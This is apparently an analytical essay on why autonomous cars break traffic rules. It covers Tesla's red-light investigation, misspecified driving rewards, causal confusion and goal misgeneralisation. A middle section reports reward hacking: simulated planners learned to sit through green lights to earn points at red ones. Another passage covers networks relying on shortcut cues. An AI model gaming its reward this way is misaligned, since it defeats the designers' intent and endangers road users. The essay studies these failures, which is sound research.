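A car that stopped before running a red light had probably detected the light, or at least something that called for a stop. The simplest explanation, that the car never detected the light, is therefore unlikely, but the software could still have switched to the wrong signal while the car was waiting.

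**The network imitates illegal driving.** People run red lights too, but mostly in particular ways, such as entering just after the light changes or turning right without quite stopping. NHTSA describes complaints of cars that "failed to stop fully", which could be a copied habit. Imitation is a harder explanation to apply when a car sets off after a long wait. In a complaint reproduced in vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), an owner in Florida said the car waited first in line at a red light for about 45 seconds, then suddenly accelerated through it. Few people do this unless they think the light is stuck or mistake another lane's signal for their own. NHTSA included the complaint in its investigation, but nobody has independently verified it.

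If the network did copy the habit, the choice between a misspecified objective and goal misgeneralisation again depends on what the training rewarded.

**The network follows a cue that usually coincides with a green light.** In most recordings, the driver's light turns green at about the time that cars in the next lane start moving, cross traffic stops, or the wait reaches its usual length. A network could learn to rely on these cues, and driving networks have learned similar shortcuts in laboratory experiments. If it relied on the movement of neighbouring cars, it would follow them through a red light when only the turn lane had a green arrow. The Florida complaint would fit a cue of this kind, though it doesn't mention whether any other cars moved.

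A network that followed such a cue and ignored its own light would probably have led to far more than a few dozen reports. Suppose 100,000 cars using FSD each wait at ten red lights a day, and the cue is misleading on one wait in 200. The cars would attempt 5,000 violations a day. Even if drivers stopped nearly all of these and seldom complained, a few dozen reports would be surprisingly few. More plausibly, the network also uses the light, and the cue matters only when the light is hard to see or to match to a lane. A single violation could then involve both a perception error and a learned shortcut.

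The shortcut could be a failure of either capability robustness or goal robustness. The network might wrongly infer from the movement of neighbouring cars that its own light is green. Or it might have learned to go when they go, regardless of the light's colour. That would be much closer to the CoinRun agent running to the end of the level, and it would count as goal misgeneralisation if the training signal was correct.

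The wrong-way incidents need separate explanations. People seldom turn into oncoming traffic past a wrong-way sign, so a car that does has more likely misread the road than copied human drivers. But drivers do go straight from turn-only lanes, or turn from through lanes when they notice their exit too late. A car that does this may be imitating them, misreading the arrows on the road, or putting its planned route ahead of the lane markings. In the last case, ranking the markings above the route would make the car miss the turn and find another way.

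### What would separate the explanations

Tesla's engineers could rerun a recorded violation in simulation with changes to the network's input. The table gives the most likely result if a single explanation fully accounted for the violation.

| Evidence | Missed or wrongly assigned light | Copied illegal driving | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal recorded for the car's own lane | green or none | red | red, or green inferred from the cue |
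| Rerun with the car's own red light made unmistakable | stays | goes | usually goes |
| Rerun with the neighbouring cars kept still | goes | goes | stays |
| Where violations cluster | confusing or poorly visible signals | places where people often run lights | places where neighbouring lanes move first |

Making the light unmistakable is a practical substitute for the corrected-belief test. An end-to-end network may contain no separate statement such as "my light is red" for an engineer to correct, but an engineer can always change the image. The recorded signal in the first row needs more caution because the network may use one output to draw the traffic light on the driver's screen and another to control the car. A red light on the screen therefore doesn't prove that the network used it to control the car.

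NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the evidence in the first row. In its letter, the agency requires a timeline of every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include which signals the software perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The agency also asks how FSD resolves such conflicts and what Tesla believes caused the violations. It requests any relevant simulations, but doesn't specifically require reruns of the kind in the table.

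Tesla spent months collecting its answers for NHTSA. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 records to check by hand because its keyword search had returned many unrelated to traffic violations, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). When NHTSA granted another extension in February, it noted that Tesla was preparing vehicle logs and video for submission. NHTSA set a deadline of 13 April for the description of Tesla's tests and software changes, and gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines.

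None of this evidence appears to be public. The published complaints describe what owners saw from the driver's seat, which can establish that a car moved on red but seldom why. The visibility investigation suggests that the evidence may stay confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of that investigation's 55 public documents were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of Tesla's responses has no public version.

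## Driving objectives that go wrong in experiments

Outsiders can't rerun Tesla's red-light violations with changed inputs, but researchers who train their own driving software in simulators can do this with its failures. They can read the reward used to train the software, give it perfect information about the road, or remove a single input and see what changes. They have found many badly written objectives, as well as networks that learned misleading cues from good examples. Most of the cars with those networks drove worse but did not pursue a different goal. The closest case to goal misgeneralisation is a car that steers towards the next point on its route instead of following the road.

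### How many crashes a reward allows

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the car points at each moment of a trip. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out, without training any cars, what such functions favour. They reviewed 19 papers and reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers who designed them. Then they added up the points for a trip where the car arrives, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked.

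Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. But seven of the nine reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the drive more points. The table shows four of the nine. Their totals depend on the researchers' assumptions about distance and speed.

| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original reward for the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
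| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. Its original reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which is equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also ended the trip, so the car still scored best by arriving. But a car that crashed halfway on every trip would have outscored one that never set out. The parked car in the third row scores so badly because it continuously loses points for being below the desired speed.

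For the two functions that ranked the crash last, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked earn the same when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}$$

For the intersection, $p$ is about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision. The stricter of the two, for a system called LeTS-Drive, required 1.02 km. (The appendix prints its crash total as −515.71, which would give only 0.2 km, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which fits the published result.) The researchers estimate that even at 1.02 km per collision, a car would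 crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

These are very pure examples of misspecified objectives, because the calculation doesn't involve the car's beliefs. But it shows only what the rewards favoured, not how the trained cars drove. Eight of the ten papers also gave points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and only three of those reported how many points their trained cars earned. When a car from one of the other five crashed often, readers couldn't tell whether the reward had encouraged crashing or training had failed to maximise the reward.

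One could defend the low penalties as an aid to learning. For the original CARLA reward to break even at one crash per million kilometres, on 1 km trips, the crash penalty would have to be about a billion points, compared with 1,003 for arriving. With a penalty that large, a car that crashes constantly early in training would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The eight designers who described their own methods had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which may fit the reward to one learning method and one set of test roads.

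These were research prototypes, and one was a racing game, so the results don't imply that any robotaxi company weights crashes this badly. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers give too little attention to reward design, and noted that the same limitations apply to the objectives of conventional planners made of separate modules.

### What a good drive is

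Raising the penalty for crashes is fairly straightforward compared with defining the rest of good driving. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent one day a week at Waymo for six years. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled worrying there about how to define passenger comfort, or driving that "doesn't freak people out". Another problem was deciding when a car should cross a double line. This is technically illegal in California, but people sometimes want the car to do it, for instance to pass a broken-down lorry. An absolute ban would leave the car stuck behind the lorry, while a modest penalty would let it cross whenever that saved enough time.

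Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. Knox and colleagues compared a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the requested distance on average, so a reward proportional to distance scores them equally, although the researchers would much prefer the service that cancels.

According to Dragan, such difficulties led researchers to learn rewards from human feedback instead of writing them down. But she said of AI models in general that learned objectives are still imperfect, and that they have done little harm so far because the models can't yet pursue them very well in new situations. This is close to Mikulik's argument that competence makes a wrong objective more dangerous. Knox and colleagues add that, in practice, there is no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing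 the right one.

### Collecting points at red lights

In a more recent experiment, some simulated cars exploited a hand-written reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained planners in the CARLA simulator with the reward from Roach, an earlier and widely used system. This reward adds up points for matching a desired speed, position and heading that hand-written rules calculate at each moment. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns full points for speed. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Some of the planners learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

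The simulator gave the planners the true state of the road, so they had not misread the green light as red. In effect, this was the corrected-belief test, and the car still did the wrong thing. The car also did well on the designers' own measure, so by Langosco and colleagues' criterion the failure was due to a misspecified objective, not goal misgeneralisation.

Many of the planners eventually stopped waiting. An example with invented figures shows why this habit could appear and then fade. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each second at the desired speed, lights are red for 27 seconds out of every 30, and a trip lasts at most 300 seconds. Waiting at one light for the whole trip, even when it is green, earns 270 points. Perfect driving earns 300, but a beginner that crashes after 100 seconds, ending the trip, earns at most 100. Waiting earns more points until the car can drive for about 270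 seconds without a crash. A clumsy car therefore gains more from exploiting this reward than a skilled one, which is the reverse of the usual worry. The final planners still slowed down more than usual as they approached green lights, and Jaeger and colleagues presumed that the planners were trying to catch the next red light.

Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an unintended way to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the reward function is flawed and cases where the environment leaves a loophole, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The waiting cars fit both descriptions, since longer green lights would have made the trick earn less reward without any change to the reward function.

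The Roach reward also led to a failure that looks similar but was a capability failure, because the planners did badly even by the flawed reward. When the researchers quadrupled the experience used for each training update, the driving score (the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions) fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. The planners had stopped driving on many routes, which received a high reward for position and heading but a low one for speed. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

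Jaeger and colleagues replaced the Roach reward with a much simpler one:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one time step. The factors $p_t$ reduce it for lesser violations, such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and incurs a penalty $T$ of 1. A car can get at most 100 points by completing the route and gets none for waiting. With the larger updates, the new reward raised the driving score to 38, and with 300 million samples of experience the score reached 64.

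The new reward follows Knox and colleagues' advice to measure outcomes without prescribing how to achieve them. By the paper's figures, though, it would still fail their comparison with a parked car, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 points minus 1, while a car that never moves earns at most 0. A flawless trip still earns the most, so the fault matters only for cars that sometimes crash, which includes every real car. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that beginners would not lose points by starting to drive, the defence Knox and colleagues had anticipated.

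Rewards based on human judgement have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a benchmark that compares a car's planned path with up to three paths that people have rated. The benchmark checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds ahead, so a plan could swerve between those times without lowering its score. It also counts only the best match, so training could favour whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, the researchers checked the plan at every second from 1 to 5 and weighted the paths by their ratings, which the car cannot influence. Both loopholes are visible in the benchmark's formula, so people can find them before a car exploits them.

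Another way to repair a faulty reward is to keep it as written and correct it using human comparisons of the resulting behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that this worked substantially better than learning a whole reward from comparisons on standard test problems chosen to provoke reward hacking.

### More information, worse driving

A car that learns by imitating recorded drivers isn't trained on a reward, but it can still learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to brake from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from this light, so it learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays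 off until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

The dashboard is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in a hill-climbing task, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They gave one network the expert's previous action as an extra input and compared it with a network without it. In the Atari games, this input was a small number on the screen. Networks with the extra input needed far more demonstrations or failed altogether. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately on recordings it had not trained on, but it scored lower when it played.

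Their driving figures come from another team's earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. That team trained two networks to drive, identical except that only one received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
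| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the recordings better but drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The likely reason is that past positions reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. The other team had not blamed causal confusion, and the collision counts varied widely, so the driving evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later focused on this tendency to copy the previous action and described it as widespread, but noted that de Haan and colleagues had tested their remedy in simplified settings, with the misleading cue added deliberately.

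Read literally, the corrected-belief test wrongly attributes the dashboard failure to a wrong objective. Making the pedestrian unmistakable would not help, because the network ignores pedestrians when it decides whether to brake. But the network doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' ability condition, because it has never learned to brake for pedestrians. "Brake when the brake light is on" isn't much of an alternative goal either, since the car doesn't use any skill to achieve it. Causal confusion of this kind is a capability failure, because it is a spurious correlation that destroys competence.

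*GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common, and uses recordings of where people look to guide a network's attention towards what matters. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) doesn't mention causal confusion, but its method should expose it. The method lets the trained car drive in simulation, traces its errors back to decisions several steps earlier, and trains it on corrected versions of those decisions. A car that only repeats its last action can look excellent when tested on recordings of other drivers, but it will soon go wrong in simulation, where the last action was its own.

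### Three cars that hesitate at a green light

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a related fault in CARLA, called the inertia problem. Cars that had learned by imitation sometimes stopped, for instance at a red light, and never set off again. If a light stays red for 30 seconds and the car records ten images a second, the car stays still in about 299 of the 300 images and starts to move in one. A network that learned "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" would be right for 99.7 percent of those images.

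The researchers counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures grew with the amount of data. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions. The extra recordings evidently contained more of the same ordinary driving, which strengthened the misleading pattern. The recorded driver was a program that obeyed the rules and had full information about the road, so bad examples did not cause the failures.

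To address this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading and more on what was visible. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town with new weather, the change raised the share of successful trips from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic.

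The inertia problem is better diagnosed as a capability failure, although it comes closer to goal misgeneralisation than the dashboard example does because the car kept its skills. The car drove to the light competently and could presumably drive on if something got it moving. But a broken car also stands still, so standing still gives little evidence of a goal. The remedy also improved how the network used what it saw, without changing its objective of imitating the driver.

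A car stopped at a green light might equally have learned to wait through training on the Roach reward. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a third kind of hesitation. The example driver used only four speeds, 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h, but the network that imitated it also used the speeds in between. As the network approached a green light, it slowed down because the light might turn red, and its output was a compromise between driving on and stopping. The compromise had some value, since a version that averaged the speeds according to its confidence in each hit 0.83 vehicles per kilometre, compared with 1.25 for a version that always chose the single most likely speed.

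All three cars can annoy the driver behind them in much the same way, but different changes should get them moving:

| Reason for hesitating | Change that should help | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed has become a cue to stay still | Feed the network a false, higher speed | capability failure |
| Standing at a red light earns points | Remove those points | misspecified objective |
| The network averages over possible futures | Make it certain that the light will stay green | caution under uncertainty |

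Codevilla and colleagues also trained two networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other stopped a lot, even when there was no danger, and ran out of time more often. Both cars had the same designers, data and training objective, so the difference did not reflect how much the designers cared about safety or progress. Outsiders who infer a company's priorities from how its cars behave could mistake such random differences for deliberate choices.

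### Steering for the next point on the route

The strongest candidate for goal misgeneralisation comes from the same 2023 work by Jaeger and colleagues. Many imitation-trained systems in CARLA receive their route as target points, map locations in the middle of the lane about 30 metres apart. These systems recovered well from steering errors, although nobody had trained them to. To find out why, the researchers trained two versions of a widely used system called TransFuser, one that received target points and one that received only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The version with target points completed 84 percent of its route on average and never strayed far from it. The version with only commands completed 56 percent and strayed far from its route 0.86 times per kilometre.

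The researchers then forced cars out of their lanes. The planned path bent towards the nearest target point, regardless of the road's shape. The recorded driver had always passed through these points, so steering towards them had always been right in training. Doing so also usually brings a displaced car back to the middle of its lane. But if the next point lies beyond a bend, steering straight for it cuts the corner. Both TransFuser and another leading system drove into the opposing lane this way in an unfamiliar town at night.

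TransFuser also produces a map of the road around the car, and this map was quite accurate at the moment the car steered across the road. Under the corrected-belief test, that suggests a wrong objective. But Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the steering part of the network never received the map's information in a usable form, because an averaging step discarded where things were. They replaced that step with a component that preserves locations, and then added training examples in which the car started from displaced positions.

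| Version | Route completed | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 1.04 |
| With locations preserved | 93% | 0.55 |
| With displaced examples as well | 90% | 0.10 |

The repair test therefore suggests a capability failure, since the first change only helped the network use what it already perceived. The effect of the added examples is ambiguous, because they could have taught the car how to recover or made it rely less on the target points.

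The case is closer under Shah and colleagues' definition. Driving into the opposing lane is inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with the goal of reaching the next target point. The training signal was also sound, since the recorded driver never cut a corner. The doubt is whether TransFuser was still able to drive properly. It could follow bends in ordinary conditions, but it used the shortcut of steering for the target point in unfamiliar ones, when it may no longer have been able to follow the road. If so, steering for the point was a fallback, and calling it a goal would overstate the evidence.

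Jaeger and colleagues call the behaviour a shortcut. No published driving experiment seems to claim goal misgeneralisation by name, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues demonstrated it only in simple grid worlds. Moving the target point could settle whether the shortcut is an example, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Researchers could place the point off the road on a familiar street, in daylight, where the car is known to drive well. If the car stayed in its lane, it would be using the target point only as a fallback. If it left the road and skilfully avoided obstacles to reach the point, it would meet all three of Shah and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralisation.

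## Whether the record can separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief

Researchers can move a target point and watch what their simulated car does. After a crash on a real street, outsiders usually have only an account of what the car did and the manufacturer's explanation. It's reasonable to doubt that anyone can diagnose a wrong goal from this evidence. Some doubts are about goals in general and would remain even if companies published every recording. Others are about how little companies are required to report.

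### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The most general objection comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that try to work out what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent that might make mistakes, including a car. They divide the agent into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $f$, which turns that reward into behaviour. Their "planner" is much broader than the path-planning part of a car, because it includes every bias and false belief that comes between the goal and the action. The observer sees only the policy $\pi$, meaning what the agent does in each situation, and looks for pairs that satisfy

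$$f(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function, some planner produces the agent's policy $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because this argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and find that absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. The table applies their examples to a car that usually drives properly but hits a pole.

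| Reward | Planner | What it implies about the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | ignores the reward and does what the car does | the car had no goal |
| 1 for whatever the car does, 0 for anything else | picks the highest immediate reward | the car wanted to hit the pole and succeeded |
| The same with a minus sign | picks the lowest immediate reward | the car wanted to do anything else and failed |
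| High for arriving, very low for collisions | competent, but misjudges some poles | the car made a mistake |

The first three pairs are barely longer to write down than the car's behaviour itself. The sensible fourth pair is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly which mistakes the car makes. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length, so a car that drives perfectly could be trying to crash and be as bad at it as possible.

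The result has two weaknesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. But a milder version of the problem appears in the braking example, where only the product of $p$ and $D$ affects what the car does. If someone halved the car's $p$ for every object on the road and doubled its $D$, the car would brake in the same places.

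### What an experiment adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people evidently share many of them, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. A commenter under Mikulik's post gave a more practical reply, that the paper shows only that observed behaviour is not enough without further assumptions, and "we have additional information all the time". People can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and researchers can run experiments, such as fine-tuning a system to find out whether it was able to do the task.

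In the braking example, we can separate a wrong goal from a wrong belief if we make the modest assumption that a car approaching a large concrete wall in daylight, with working sensors, puts $p$ close to 1. Whether it brakes then depends almost entirely on whether $D$ is above 1. If it drives into the wall although it could have stopped, its $D$ is too low. The corrected-belief test can work because the experiment fixes $p$, which lets engineers infer from the car's behaviour whether $D$ is too low. The assumption about the wall could be false, but they can repeat the experiment with other walls and other sensors.

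Engineers can also look beyond the car's behaviour, since the software in a car with separate components may log its $p$. A number labelled "probability" may not function as a belief, but engineers can check it against the world, because about one in 100 of the objects that the software rated at 0.01 should turn out to be solid. They can't check $D$ this way, because it is a value rather than a forecast.

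The discussion under Mikulik's post also mentions a capability failure unrelated to perception. Many robots plan a path by improving a rough one in small steps. They can get stuck with a path that no small change would improve, even though a very different path would be much better. One commenter had heard from Anca Dragan that the planners in self-driving cars have this problem. An observer who assumed that such a car always finds its best path would infer a goal it doesn't have.

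Anyone with access to the car's cost function can check for a search failure by running a slower, more thorough search afterwards and scoring both paths with the car's own costs. If the new path scores better, the car's original search missed it, which is a capability failure. If the path the car took still scores best, the fault lies in the costs or in the car's beliefs.

William_S, another commenter on Mikulik's post, proposed a way to measure competence separately from the goal:

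1. Infer a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new situation.
2. Train a fresh system until it does as well on that reward as the original.
3. Count the training steps this took.

A high count would suggest that the original system was doing something skilful, whatever its goal. For example, the simulated car that steers for the next point on its route might leave the road, dodge obstacles and reach the point. A new system would presumably need a lot of training to match that. If the car stood still at a green light instead, a new system could match it almost immediately. The measure would therefore help show whether a car in an unfamiliar place is still competent, which the simulator experiments left open.

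The method's weakness is its first step, inferring the reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be impossible without assumptions. Small errors in the assumed model of how the agent plans can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the method returned a reward of 1 for whatever the car does. Then a car whose steering had failed would look like an expert at its own odd swerving, and the fresh system might need many steps to copy it. The number of steps is informative only if a person would recognise the inferred reward as a goal.

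### Wrong goals that testing removes

Another objection is that wrong goals, even if detectable in principle, probably wouldn't reach the road. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, points out that in practice a system with the wrong goal often just looks incompetent. One image classifier learned that tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant, which worked on its training pictures but would make it bad at diagnosing cancer from more varied ones. Developers tend not to release systems that perform badly, so Hadshar concludes that systems with very misgeneralised goals are unlikely to be deployed if their competence suffers too. All the review's examples of goal misgeneralisation came from demonstrations, not deployed systems.

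This affects what we can learn from a lack of clear cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone sees a 50 percent chance that driving networks often learn wrong goals in training and a 50 percent chance that they almost never do. If wrong goals were common and companies released every network they trained, a clear case might have had a 90 percent chance of appearing by now. Seeing none would then lower the probability that wrong goals are common from 50 to about 9 percent. But if testing removes most of the bad networks, that chance might be only 20 percent. Seeing none would then lower the probability only to about 44 percent, so it would be very weak evidence that wrong goals are rare.

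Testing removes some wrong goals more reliably than others. It would expose a car that ignored red lights within a day. But a goal that conflicts with the intended one once every 10 million miles, on average, has about a 61 percent chance of causing no trouble in 5 million miles of testing. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in mid-2025, would run into that conflict about once every five weeks. So if goal misgeneralisation reaches the road, we should expect it to cause occasional strange incidents in unusual places, as rare capability failures also do.

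The filter is also weaker for objectives that the developers chose. Tesla's testers would have had no reason to reject a car for rolling through a stop sign when the company had designed it to do so. We therefore expect misspecified objectives to be more common than goal misgeneralisation among released cars, even if the two were equally common in development. Across AI more generally, Hadshar found strong evidence that systems exploit badly specified goals but only speculative evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

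Hadshar adds that existing examples show only that a system behaves as if it had a wrong goal, since nobody can yet look inside and find the goal itself. The system may just be following a poor rule of thumb. Hadshar also considers the reply that this makes no difference if a capable system consistently acts on the wrong goal. For a car, this reply seems right about safety, since pedestrians are in the same danger either way. But the distinction matters for prediction, because a car that pursues a goal will find new ways to reach it when something blocks the old one, while a car following a rule of thumb will not.

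### What companies have to report

Much of the evidence about cars comes from their manufacturers. Waymo chose words such as "reasoned" in the school bus filing, and a company can use such words for a written rule, a comparison of scores for possible actions, or the output of a trained network. Recall reports exist to get products repaired, and a description that is good enough for that purpose may be too vague to show whether a car had a wrong goal or a wrong belief.

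Crash reports contain even less about causes. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to named companies, and only to crashes in which an ADS or driver assistance was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The next table shows how these rules would treat several kinds of failure from the earlier cases.

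| Failure | Report due |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | within five days |
| A robotaxi damages a pole and drives away | by the 15th of the following month |
| A car with driver assistance runs a red light and dents another car, with no airbag deployed and nobody taken to hospital | none |
| A robotaxi passes a loading school bus without touching anything | none |
| A car rolls through an empty all-way stop | none |

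The last two rows are a serious gap here because the school bus violations and the rolling stops are some of the best evidence of what cars prioritize, and neither would produce a crash report. Counting crash reports would probably overstate how dominant capability failures are, since a car that misjudges an object is likely to hit it, while a car with bad priorities may break the law for months before it hits anything. NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash, as it did with the school bus violations and the rolling stops.

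The reports that companies do file don't explain much either. After a serious crash, a company must send an update if it learns something new about fields such as the damage, the car's earlier movement, the airbags and the availability of data. None of these fields covers what the software perceived, predicted or weighed. That information would fit best in the narrative, a free-text field, but the narrative is one of three fields that a company may claim as confidential. The company must give reasons for the claim, and NHTSA can reject it. Companies face fines of up to $27,874 a day if they fail to report fully or truthfully, so what they report is probably mostly accurate.

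However, NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies had classified driver assistance as an ADS, and others had classified an ADS as driver assistance. If a company can misidentify the kind of system that was driving, its brief account of why the car acted as it did deserves some caution.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA responded to public comments on the order and left it unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' burden. It also declined to require more detailed data, such as the timing of traffic signals, which would help explain why cars run red lights. Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA thought this would delay information it needs quickly.

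These decisions suit the order's purpose. NHTSA calls it an early-warning mechanism for identifying crashes that may need investigation. The agency expects about 5,400 ADS crashes a year to be reportable and estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time. An engineer accounts for one of those hours, which is too short to rerun a car's decision with corrected beliefs. Investigators can ask more detailed questions later, but the answers may stay confidential, as they did with Tesla.

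NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on its scope. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a July letter to Congress in which the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. Shared data would help diagnose failures only if it included each car's beliefs and plans, as well as its movements and collisions.

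### Whether a car needs goals to go wrong

Some people think the distinction hardly applies to driving, because a car has simple goals, such as reaching its destination without hitting anything, and the difficulty is all in the execution. To avoid Elaine Herzberg, Uber's test car needed to detect that something solid was moving into its lane, not to have better goals.

The trouble with this view is that streets will always contain things a car can't identify. A car that stopped for all of them would be very slow, so its designers have to decide what it should do when it doesn't know what is ahead. Uber's one-second wait was one such decision. Even if better recognition had saved Herzberg, the car would have followed the same rule at the next object it couldn't identify.

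The competence view is still partly right. A car with a $D$ of 100 brakes when $p$ is above 0.01, and a car with a $D$ of 20 brakes when $p$ is above 0.05, so they act differently only when $p$ falls between those values. If perception were so good that $p$ was nearly always below 0.001 or above 0.99, the two cars would drive almost identically, although one gives five times as much weight to avoiding damage. Good perception makes moderate errors of priority nearly harmless, but it also hides them, so a developer might discover them only when fog or an unfamiliar object makes $p$ intermediate. Severe errors, such as a $D$ below 1, would still be harmful even with good perception.

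Objects that fit none of the software's categories also complicate the corrected-belief test, since it isn't obvious what an accurate belief about them would be. In practice, testers can correct the properties that matter for driving, such as size, weight and movement, and leave the label as "unknown". If the car still drives into a heavy, slow-moving unknown object, its designers can't blame the missing label.

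### Replaying an incident

Simulated reruns, such as those suggested for Tesla's red-light violations, could separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal if the company tested each one separately. The company would first run the original recording through the exact software version that was driving and confirm that it makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, for instance because the failure depended on a delay in the car's computer, any later result would be hard to interpret. The company would then do one rerun that corrects only the facts the software got wrong, and another that changes only the cost weights. Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash changed both at once, so it couldn't separate them.

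Replays become less reliable the longer they run. Once the simulated car brakes where the real one did not, the recording no longer shows what other people would have done. A driver behind might have braked too, or a pedestrian might have stepped back. Simulators can model these reactions, but then the result depends on the model. The car's first decision after the correction is fairly reliable evidence, and usually the decision that matters for the diagnosis.

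A replay can also succeed without showing which number was wrong. Raising either $p$ or $D$ would have stopped the first car in the braking example, so the company needs a separate standard for each number.

For $p$, the standard is how often similar objects turned out to be solid. Suppose the software rated 1,000 objects in the fleet's records at about 0.005. If 40 of them were solid, the estimate was eight times too low, and the belief was at fault. If only five were solid, the estimate was sound, and the company has to consider whether $D$ was too low or the car took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. For $D$, the standard might be the company's written safety policy, or the value implied by the car's behaviour in other situations. A car that brakes hard for a traffic cone but not for a similar risk to a cyclist has inconsistent priorities, regardless of how accurate its perception was.

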